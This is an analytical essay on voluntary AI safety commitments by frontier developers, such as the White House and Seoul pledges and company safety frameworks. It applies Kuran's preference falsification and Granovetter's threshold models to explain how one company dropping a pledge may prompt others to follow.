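# Cascades of Corporate Conformity and the Fragility of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

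## What AI companies have promised and how a promise is dropped

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make, without being legally required to, about how they will test, secure and release their systems. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because governments have written few binding rules for that work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the industry's risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

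Several developers have since loosened their promises, and some of their rivals have done the same. When one company defects, meaning it leaves, rewrites or breaks a pledge that others still keep, does its defection cause others to follow? And can a pledge be designed to prevent this?

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight promises, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. They would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model,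 which anyone with a copy can run) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two promises are looser. The companies would prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Eight more companies signed that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody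 undid the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Congress has not passed a federal law to replace them, so promises meant to be temporary have become open-ended.

The promises are loosely worded. In July 2023, those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released. Read literally, they did not apply to a company whose new model merely matched the leader's. The companies that signed in September got a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version specifies what should happen after a bad test result. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the companies had not explained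 how red-teaming would inform the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let the public download one. A company could find something alarming in testing and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its promise.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large pledge partly closed that gap. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. All seven of the original White House signatories signed again, and the new names included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and Zhipu.ai, then the only Chinese signatory. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February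 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. By then Chinese companies had also made separate domestic promises, in language the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar.

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and say what the company would do if a model reached it. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. This goes much further than anything in the White House list. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". Under the text, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's approach also "may evolve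 in the future" as long as the company publishes its reasons.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will, if necessary, delay release or further development until it does.

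Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the earliest of these frameworks, and its handling of biological weapons is a good example of how they work. The policy began with a capability threshold, which a model crossed if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks (Anthropic, 2023). The company defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It classed models past this threshold as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), on a scale loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens.

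Anthropic promised to check for warning signs every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken with no improvement in methods.) It designed the tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. If a test gives its warning at an effective compute of C, the real danger should lie near 6C. A model just under C at one check can reach at most about 4C before the next, which is still short of the danger. The margin depends on how well the tests measure a model's abilities, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put an upper bound on what a model can do.

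To train or even store an ASL-3 model, the company had to secure the weights well enough that hackers, terrorists and industrial spies would be unlikely to steal them, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get meaningful help from it towards causing a catastrophe. It expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic.

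Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready. It could resume if closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, once it had written new tests and amended the policy. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards existed. If the model had already gone well past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights immediately and its leadership would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Its later summary, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes the pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

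Two provisions about other developers in Anthropic's 2023 policy bear directly on whether one defection leads to another. Anthropic measured danger against a baseline that excluded rival AI systems, expressly to avoid a race to the bottom in which one company's dangerous model made another's acceptable. It also expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It did not list an ordinary commercial rival pulling ahead as such an emergency.

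Other companies' frameworks vary a lot. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve it could find in December 2025. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include a procedure for updating the policy, so the companies can all revise their commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still set the capability thresholds themselves.

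### Who makes the pledge, and what it costs

Anthropic adopted its policy "unilaterally", in its words. The White House and Seoul commitments are joint pledges, as is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. That accord had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The line between solo and joint pledges is blurry in practice. At Seoul, the companies jointly promised that each would write its own rules, which produced a dozen solo pledges that vary in strictness.

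A company needs only its own consent to change a solo pledge. For Anthropic, that meant a board vote after consulting a trust the company had set up as part of its governance. The White House and Seoul pledges are joint, but neither text makes one signatory's obligations depend on what another does. If one company withdraws, the others' obligations stay the same, and any pressure on them to follow comes from outside the text.

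The strength of that pressure depends on how much a company gives up to keep the pledge. Some promises serve the company's own interests. The White House signatories agreed that red-teaming is "essential for building successful products" and that unreleased weights are core intellectual property, and a sensible company would test its products and protect its trade secrets without being asked. Other promises require spending on bounties for people who find flaws, watermarking tools, weeks of expert time, and research on bias. A rival that skips these saves money, but the advantage is seldom decisive.

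A promise to pause is different because it can make a company lose its lead, and how far it falls behind depends on what its competitors do. If every frontier developer stops for three months, their ranking hardly changes, but if one stops while four carry on, it may never catch up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen further. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which developers compete to solve safety problems because they have to solve them to keep scaling. In both accounts companies respond to one another, but the accounts differ on whether this weakens or strengthens safety commitments, and only the companies' record can settle that.

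If-then commitments also postpone most of the burden on a company until a dangerous capability appears. The Carnegie Endowment's paper counts it as a strength that people who expect such capabilities soon and people who expect them never can agree on the same if-then rule, since the sceptics foresee little burden beyond running the tests. This makes signatures easier to collect but less informative, because a company that signed in 2023 or 2024 had not yet shown that it would keep its commitment when the capability appeared and its rivals were close behind.

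### Three forms of defection

The plainest way for a company to drop a pledge is to withdraw formally, by announcing that it is no longer a party. Anyone can see this happen and date it. The Seoul commitments have an official list of companies in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the page's change log shows companies joining in February 2025 and none leaving.

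A company can instead keep a pledge's name but rewrite the text to require less. This is harder to spot because most revisions are innocent. Anthropic, for example, wrote its first policy before anyone knew what the higher safety levels should require, and it said from the start that it would fill them in later. An outsider has to compare the old and new versions to tell a correction from a retreat. One clear retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reported. The document kept its title, and the version dated that April, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

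Other cases are less clear. In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. Co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Whether this counts as a defection depends on whether one goes by the website or by Clark's statement.

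The third way to drop a promise is to break it without withdrawing or rewording it. Outsiders then have to find out what the company did in private. Promises to publish something are the exception, because outsiders can see when it hasn't been published. Six of the original sixteen Seoul signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, are missing from METR's list of published frameworks ten months after the deadline. A failure to give a government tester promised access can also become public if the tester or someone close to it discloses it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to some months earlier.

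Most promises can't be checked so easily. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor its commitments, and much of the wording is too vague to establish that a company has broken them. To score companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and rely on what the companies had chosen to publish. Companies averaged 53%, but a zero may mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did.

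Working out who followed whom depends partly on how each company dropped its promise. A rival can react to a withdrawal on the day it happens, and to a rewrite once somebody has read the new version closely. It can react to a silent breach only if it hears rumours or hires people who know about it. The public record also captures announcements far better than conduct, so the first company to change its policy openly may not have been the first to stop keeping it. A competitor that revises its own policy a month later could be copying the first company, or admitting to something it had been doing for a year.

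## Preference falsification: when a company's public position differs from its private one

A company that drops a safety promise may never have wanted to make it. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for this kind of pretence, in which people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one because they perceive social pressure. He began with voters, arguing in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) that people publicly advocate a different policy from the one they would choose in a secret ballot when they gain more than they lose by doing so. A policy that few people privately want can therefore have strong public support.

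Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* is full of examples from the Soviet bloc. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein mentions one in his New Republic review of the same title. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired both the man and the novel in private.

### Choosing what to say in public

In the book, Kuran distinguishes three kinds of utility, or benefit. Intrinsic utility is what people gain from an outcome regardless of what they said about it. If a country turns against disposable plastic, investors in other packaging make money whether or not they approved, as Ross and Wang (2025) point out in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*. Reputational utility is the net payoff from other people's reactions to a stated position, from a promotion to ostracism. Expressive utility is the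 satisfaction people get from saying what they really think. People falsify a preference when the reputational gain from doing so exceeds the expressive loss.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, put this into a model of political revolutions. A government stands at 0 on a scale and an opposition at 1. Each person has a private preference x somewhere between them and chooses a public position y to maximise

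V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is reputational utility. It grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side, because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. N is the utility of integrity (Kuran's earlier name for expressive utility), and it falls as a person's public position moves away from their private one. Kuran assumes that everyone does better by backing one of the two sides than by standing alone in the middle.

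An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a false statement. Suppose the government's position is 0 and the opposition's is 1. R is the share of people on the same side, plus a constant that is the same for both sides and so drops out of the comparison. N is one minus the distance between a person's private position x and public position y. Someone at x = 0.7 leans towards the opposition. If only 20% of people openly support the opposition, this person gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 from backing the government and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 from backing the opposition, so they publicly support the government despite privately preferring the opposition. A firmer opponent at x = 0.9 gets 0.9 from backing the government and 1.1 from backing the opposition, and speaks out. If the opposition's open support rises to 35%, the person at 0.7 compares 0.95 with 1.05 and switches sides without having changed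 their mind, which is how falsification can end in a sudden collapse.

The formula has no term for intrinsic utility. Kuran left it out because one person's voice has almost no effect on who governs. That reasoning doesn't apply well to frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and what one says about safety can affect what legislators require and what its rivals do. A developer might profess caution to prevent a stricter law, even if nobody would have thought less of it for keeping quiet. Its statement would still be false, but social pressure would be only part of the reason.

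Integrity is also hard to apply to companies. In an earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock, people get no utility from integrity and join the winning side as soon as doing so benefits them more. Kuran added it partly to explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stood by him at great personal risk even after he had fallen. A company can't feel ashamed, but it can lose founders and researchers who joined because of its promises, and that might have the same effect. Tullock's simpler theory is probably the better guide to companies with nobody like that to lose.

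### Knowledge falsification

People who fake a preference usually have to fake some of the reasoning behind it. Someone who pretends to favour trade quotas has to offer facts and arguments for them. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, meaning that people misrepresent what they know under perceived social pressure. A developer that privately doubted its safeguards but wanted to look confident would have to publish its test results selectively, while one that professed more fear than it felt would have to exaggerate the danger.

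This does more damage than the false preference alone because other people rely on the information. Outsiders depend heavily on developers to learn what unreleased models can do. Yet in their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues could credit only two of sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with giving the government safety information beyond what the companies published. Both did so through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

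A false preference can also become a real one. Kuran argued that people sometimes adopt the view they have been pretending to hold, because the mismatch between their public and private views is uncomfortable. Over a longer period, the objections drop out of public discussion and newcomers never hear them. Ross and Wang note that the status quo then no longer depends on falsification. If a company adopted a safety pledge for show but hired hundreds of people who took it seriously, the pledge could become sincere after some years. Likewise, people at a company that played down risks to please its investors might come to believe that the risks are small.

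### What it is easily confused with

Preference falsification misleads people about what the speaker wants, which many corporate lies do not. A company that inflates a test score to sell a model, for example, is misleading customers about the product. The two kinds of deception overlap when customers prefer to buy from companies that seem careful, because a show of caution then also helps sell the product. Kuran's concept of reputational utility is broad enough to include such rewards.

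An honest change of mind is harder to rule out. A developer could have promised in 2023 to pause, meant it, and later concluded that pausing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Outsiders can't distinguish its reversal from that of a company that never meant the promise. The difference is what the leaders thought beforehand, and their later accounts are poor evidence of that. Kuran observed that after a revolution, even people who had been content with the old regime have reason to pretend they always opposed it.

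In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group wrongly believe that the others disagree with them. The classic research concerned students who drank more than they wanted to because they overestimated how much everyone else drank. Ross and Wang distinguish this error, which is mainly about what others do, from preference falsification, in which people act on what they expect others to reward or punish. An employee may know that her colleagues share her doubts and still keep quiet because her boss doesn't share them.

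If the heads of AI companies all wanted a slower race but each thought the others didn't, an anonymous poll of them might be enough to change their behaviour. The poll would achieve very little if they already knew they agreed and kept quiet for fear of their investors.

### Whether a company has a private preference

All of this assumes that a company has a private preference to hide. Kuran wrote about individuals, who can feel uncomfortable being insincere and can reveal their real views in a secret ballot. A company consists of founders, staff and investors who often disagree, and its pledge may be a compromise that none of them would have picked.

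They may disagree so much that the company has no consistent ranking of its options. Suppose that it must decide whether to keep, soften or drop a promise to pause:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Keep | Soften | Drop |
| Investors, who like the good name but not the cost | Soften | Drop | Keep |
| Staff, who want the promise gone but think a hollow one is worst | Drop | Keep | Soften |

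If each of the three groups has one vote, keeping the promise beats softening it by two to one, softening beats dropping, and dropping beats keeping. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the company does, two of the groups would rather it did something else, and the result depends on who sets the agenda. It seems to make little sense to speak of what such a company "really wants".

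Kuran's 1995 book defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). This definition doesn't require any inner feeling, so we can apply it to a company by asking what the company would do if nobody were going to think better or worse of it. Its executives would still make proposals and its board would still vote on them, and they would reach some decision however much they disagreed.

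Ross and Wang support this approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that beliefs and preferences are things observers attribute to others to explain and predict their behaviour. On this view, economists are wrong to picture them as hidden states inside a person's head. Ross and Wang were writing about people, but the idea suits companies at least as well, because a company has no head that could contain such states.

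The reply requires a decision about who counts as the company. Suppose its leaders keep a pledge only because the staff would otherwise resign. The pledge is sincere if the staff are part of the company, but false if they are part of the audience. Perhaps the most workable definition of the company is the people with the power to change the policy, usually the chief executive and the board. This is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives a definite answer.

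Identifying a company's private preference also depends on which pressures one imagines removing. A developer that strongly wanted a slower race might still develop AI as fast as it could because its rivals were doing so. Without its audience but with its rivals still in place, it would look as if it had never cared about slowing down. Its private preference therefore has to be stated relative to what other companies are doing, and its conduct under heavy competition reveals only part of that preference.

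Sunstein's review in The New Republic raises a different objection, that the private preference isn't always the more authentic one. A racist who is ashamed of his racism may say in public what, on reflection, he thinks is right. The founders of an AI company might publish a pledge because they expect to be tempted to cut corners and want to make doing so embarrassing. If the company then cut corners once nobody was watching, it would be odd to call the pledge a lie. For companies, it is therefore safer to use "falsified" to mean only that a position depends on who is watching.

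### Overstating and understating concern

Companies can overstate or understate their concern for safety. If governments, customers and the best job candidates admire caution, a developer that mostly cares about speed has reason to sound more worried than it is. Once the admiration fades, it will want to loosen its promises, and so will any other developers that were pretending. Critics have said much the same about corporate diversity programmes.

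If investors and politicians treat worry about AI as a sign of weakness, executives and researchers who are frightened by what they are building have reason to sound calm. If one of them speaks frankly and is not punished for it, others may follow, leading to a cascade of warnings and stronger safety commitments. If companies have instead been overstating their concern, the predicted cascade is away from safety commitments.

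A company can describe the dangers of AI differently to different audiences. Its chief executive might stress them to legislators and play them down to investors, while its staff say nothing to either group.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known case of pressure on staff to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or even mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days the company began telling former employees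 that it would not enforce the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

The agreements produced self-censorship, which Kuran distinguishes from falsification because it involves withholding a view rather than expressing a false one. But because outsiders heard criticism only from people willing to risk a great deal of money, dissatisfaction at OpenAI may have looked rarer than it was. How much rarer is unknown, since many of those who signed may have had no complaint.

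Staff now have somewhat more protection. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 ruled out non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that, of twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's did this. It also found that OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate, and that most of the remaining companies scored 10% or less on encouraging staff to speak up. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development.

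### The gap between words and conduct

Companies that overstate their concern would probably do less than they promised. In the White House study, the most systematic check so far, Wang and colleagues had two people independently score each company on evidence up to the end of 2024. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

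The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the results section. Ten companies score zero in both. But companies have a good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, so a zero means less here than in any other area.

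The companies' average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a bounty is useless unless outsiders know about it. A company that published nothing about one probably didn't offer one. Some of the high scores are as uninformative as the low ones. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, largely because those with no audio or image models passed automatically. All sixteen described what their models could do, but doing so also helps them sell the models.

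Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured a different gap, between the text of the twelve frameworks and 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%, so impossibly strict criteria can't explain all of the shortfall. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. On measures to keep AI systems from escaping human control, the median was 6%.

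These scores measure how much the companies promise and are only weak evidence of whether they keep their promises. If anything, the scores count slightly against the idea that companies overstate their concern. A developer eager to seem more careful than it was could have written something much firmer than "may consider", which is almost impossible to violate. But a company that wanted credit for having a framework while committing to as little as possible would also write a vague one. Firm language doesn't prove sincerity either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

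Their report does include one case in which a company didn't do what it had said it would. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The draft of xAI's framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. It also changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. A falsified preference might come to light this way, when a company drops a standard just as it is about to constrain the company. But xAI could equally have decided that its thresholds were badly drawn, and it published no rationale that would show which explanation is right.

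A gap between a company's promises and its conduct is consistent with preference falsification, but a sincere company can also fall short. It may lack the staff or technical knowledge, or find that its rivals have made the promise too expensive to keep. Falsification also does not always leave a gap. A company that cares only about its reputation will keep every promise as long as people are checking, so a perfect record would not prove that it was sincere.

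Better evidence would have to come from places where the pressure is weaker. Internal emails or board minutes from before a reversal could show whether a company's leaders believed in the promise, though outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a leak. Researchers could also survey staff with a list experiment. Half of the respondents get a few harmless statements, and the other half get the same ones plus a sensitive one, such as "my employer is moving too fast". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. This would measure staff opinion, which may not predict what the board would do.

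Researchers can also watch what companies do when their audience changes but the work needed to keep a promise doesn't. A new government can make caution unfashionable in a few weeks, while red-teaming a model takes as many hours as before. A company that stops red-teaming at that point was probably doing it to please its audience, unless the new government has also threatened its contracts.

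## Threshold cascades: how one exit can bring others

A company that would like to drop a pledge may still not want to go first. The first to leave has to explain itself to reporters, legislators and its own staff, while the fifth may hardly make the news. If several companies are waiting for one another, a single exit might lead all the others to leave or have no effect. Researchers use threshold models to try to predict which will happen.

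### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. Each member of the crowd therefore has a threshold, the share of the group that must have joined before he does. An instigator, who would riot alone, has a threshold of 0%, and someone who would never riot has a threshold of 100%.

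A threshold reflects everything that affects a person's decision, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. Likewise, a company that cares little about safety but dreads bad publicity might have the same threshold as one that believes in its pledge but has impatient investors.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, whose thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator, with a threshold of 0, breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody follows the instigator. Granovetter expected newspapers to report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

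The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

If 30% of the group have joined, and 45% have thresholds of 30% or less, then 45% will have joined at the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r, where r is the share that has joined and F(r) is the share with thresholds of r or less, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has then already joined.

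This can produce abrupt results. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation increased towards 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold had not changed. At that point the crowd has just enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing until it reaches the thresholds of most of the others.

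### Kuran's revolutions

Kuran applied thresholds to revolutions. In his version, a person's threshold comes from the trade-off between reputation and integrity described in the previous section. His *Now out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, illustrates this with a society of ten people. Their thresholds are percentages of the population:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
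|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| After | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1 protests, and nobody else will join when the opposition is just 10% of the population. Then person 2 has a bad experience with a government office, and her threshold drops from 20% to 10%. She joins, the opposition reaches 20%, and person 3 joins too. Each new protester raises the opposition to the next person's threshold, until 90% of the population opposes the government and only person 10 still supports it. If person 3's threshold had been 30%, person 2 would still have joined after her bad experience, but nobody would have followed her.

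In the large-population version of Kuran's 1989 model, an opposition can settle at more than one size. In one of his diagrams it can settle at either 0% or 80% of the population, with a tipping point at 50%. If people come to expect 45% support, the opposition shrinks to nothing, but if they expect 55%, it grows to 80%. In another diagram the tipping point is at 20%, and beyond it the opposition grows to include everyone.

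Kuran calculated a society's "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the jump needed to start a revolution from the revolution's possible size, then dividing by the largest change possible. This gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the first diagram and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second. The government has unanimous public support in both, so an observer who went by what people said would think the two societies equally stable.

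People in this model act on what they expect others to do, so a credible report that many people secretly oppose the government can start a revolution before any of them has acted. But private discontent does not always start one. In another diagram, a fifth of the population privately wants the opposition's whole programme, but nobody says so because each would be speaking up alone.

### Why collapses surprise everyone

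Kuran collected examples to show that even people with excellent information and a great deal at stake had not seen revolutions coming. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the country an island of stability. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out in April. In 1917, three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders but nothing serious.

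His model explains their mistake. They would have needed to know how millions of people would respond to future protests, and those people had good reason to hide their likely response. Even a nearly complete list of thresholds might not have been enough, since one person's threshold can decide the outcome. The trigger can also seem to help the government. Kuran argued that in both France and Iran, the regime had recently become less repressive, which made opposition safer and let people see how much of it there was.

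After a regime falls, its collapse seems inevitable. People describe grievances they used to keep quiet about, so historians have plenty of evidence to choose from. Kuran attributed their choices to two mental shortcuts. Historians notice the facts that fit the outcome. For example, Marxist accounts of 1917 stress the strikes of the preceding decades but tend to overlook how much rarer strikes were in the last of those decades than in the one before. Historians also expect a great event to have a great cause, so they overlook a ruler's blunder or a run of bad luck. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew the outcome of an event overestimated how well they would have predicted it, and training reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

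Kuran admired Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for relying almost entirely on pre-revolutionary documents. It makes sense to take the same precaution when studying safety pledges.

### An invented example with six AI companies

Suppose six AI companies have signed the same pledge. All the numbers below are invented. Each company's weight measures how much its exit matters to the others, and the weights add up to 100. A company leaves once the combined weight of the companies that have left reaches its threshold.

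| Company | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0% |
| E | 10 | 15% |
| F | 5 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 25% |
| B | 25 | 45% |
| A | 30 | 70% |

D leaves on its own, which brings the share that has left to 10%. E would follow at 15%, so no other company follows. Five of the six companies are still keeping the pledge, and most commentators would probably call it robust.

Now suppose that a government threatens A's contracts and A gives in and leaves, although it would otherwise have stayed until 70% had gone. The share that has left rises to 40%, which is past the thresholds of E, F and C. They leave, taking it to 75%, and then B leaves too, so the pledge has lost all six companies although the government pressured only one.

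A is the largest company, but once D had left, any second exit would have had the same effect. Even F, with a weight of only 5, would have brought the share to 15% and triggered E's exit, which would have triggered C's, then B's, then A's.

The pledge can also collapse without any outside pressure. If E's threshold in the original table falls from 15% to 10%, perhaps because E has hired a less patient chief executive, then D leaves, followed by E (20%), F (25%), C (45%), B (70%) and finally A. This change lowers the six companies' average threshold only from about 29% to about 28%, so a survey of how committed they were would have missed it.

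Companies with lower average commitment can even keep a pledge longer. If all six companies had thresholds of 5%, they would hardly be committed at all, but the pledge would last indefinitely because none of them would leave first. Macy and Evtushenko make the same point about protest in *Threshold Models Revised*. A keen group stays still if it has no instigator, while a less keen group can cascade if its thresholds are evenly spread.

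What protected the pledge in the original example was the gap between 10%, where D's exit left the total, and 15%, where E would have moved. Closing that gap cost the pledge all six companies. Someone trying to save it might be tempted to work on A, the most important signatory. But with E at 10%, raising A's threshold from 70% to 90% would save only A, while moving E back to 15% would save everyone except D. (The design of a pledge can raise thresholds too, as a later section discusses.)

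It also matters who leaves first. Suppose that D's threshold is 12% and the others are as in the table, so that nobody leaves unprompted. If outside pressure forces out A, B or C, all the other companies follow, but none follow if it forces out D, E or F. A government that wanted to end the pledge would need to pressure only one of the three largest companies.

### From crowds to a handful of companies

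Granovetter and Kuran wrote about crowds and whole populations, and several of their assumptions fit AI companies badly. In a crowd of 100, each new rioter adds one percentage point to the total. A single company can add 20 or 30, enough to push the total past a gap between thresholds that would have stopped a crowd.

Chance also matters more in a small group, though Granovetter showed that it matters a good deal even in a large one. He imagined a city in which one person in a hundred has each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In a crowd that matched the city exactly, everyone would riot. But 37% of the crowds would contain no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%), and another 14% would have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds would produce one rioter or none. With only six companies, one change of chief executive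 alters a sixth of the group, so of two industries that took their pledges equally seriously, one could easily keep them while the other abandoned them.

Large companies, unlike members of a crowd, also have reason to consider how others will respond to their decisions. Kuran assumed that even the most influential individual has a very small weight and so ignores his own effect on the outcome. Company A, with a weight of 30, can't reasonably ignore its effect. It might stay because it knows that its exit would finish the pledge. Or it might leave early because it expects others to follow and doesn't expect to be criticised alone for long. A simple threshold can't represent this calculation, which may be the most serious problem with applying the model to frontier developers.

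The example also assumes that each company gives all the others equal weight, but a company may care mostly about its closest competitor. Granovetter explored this kind of unequal influence by counting friends double. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not join a riot when 48 of 100 people had joined. But if he had 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them were rioting, he would in effect see 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and would join.

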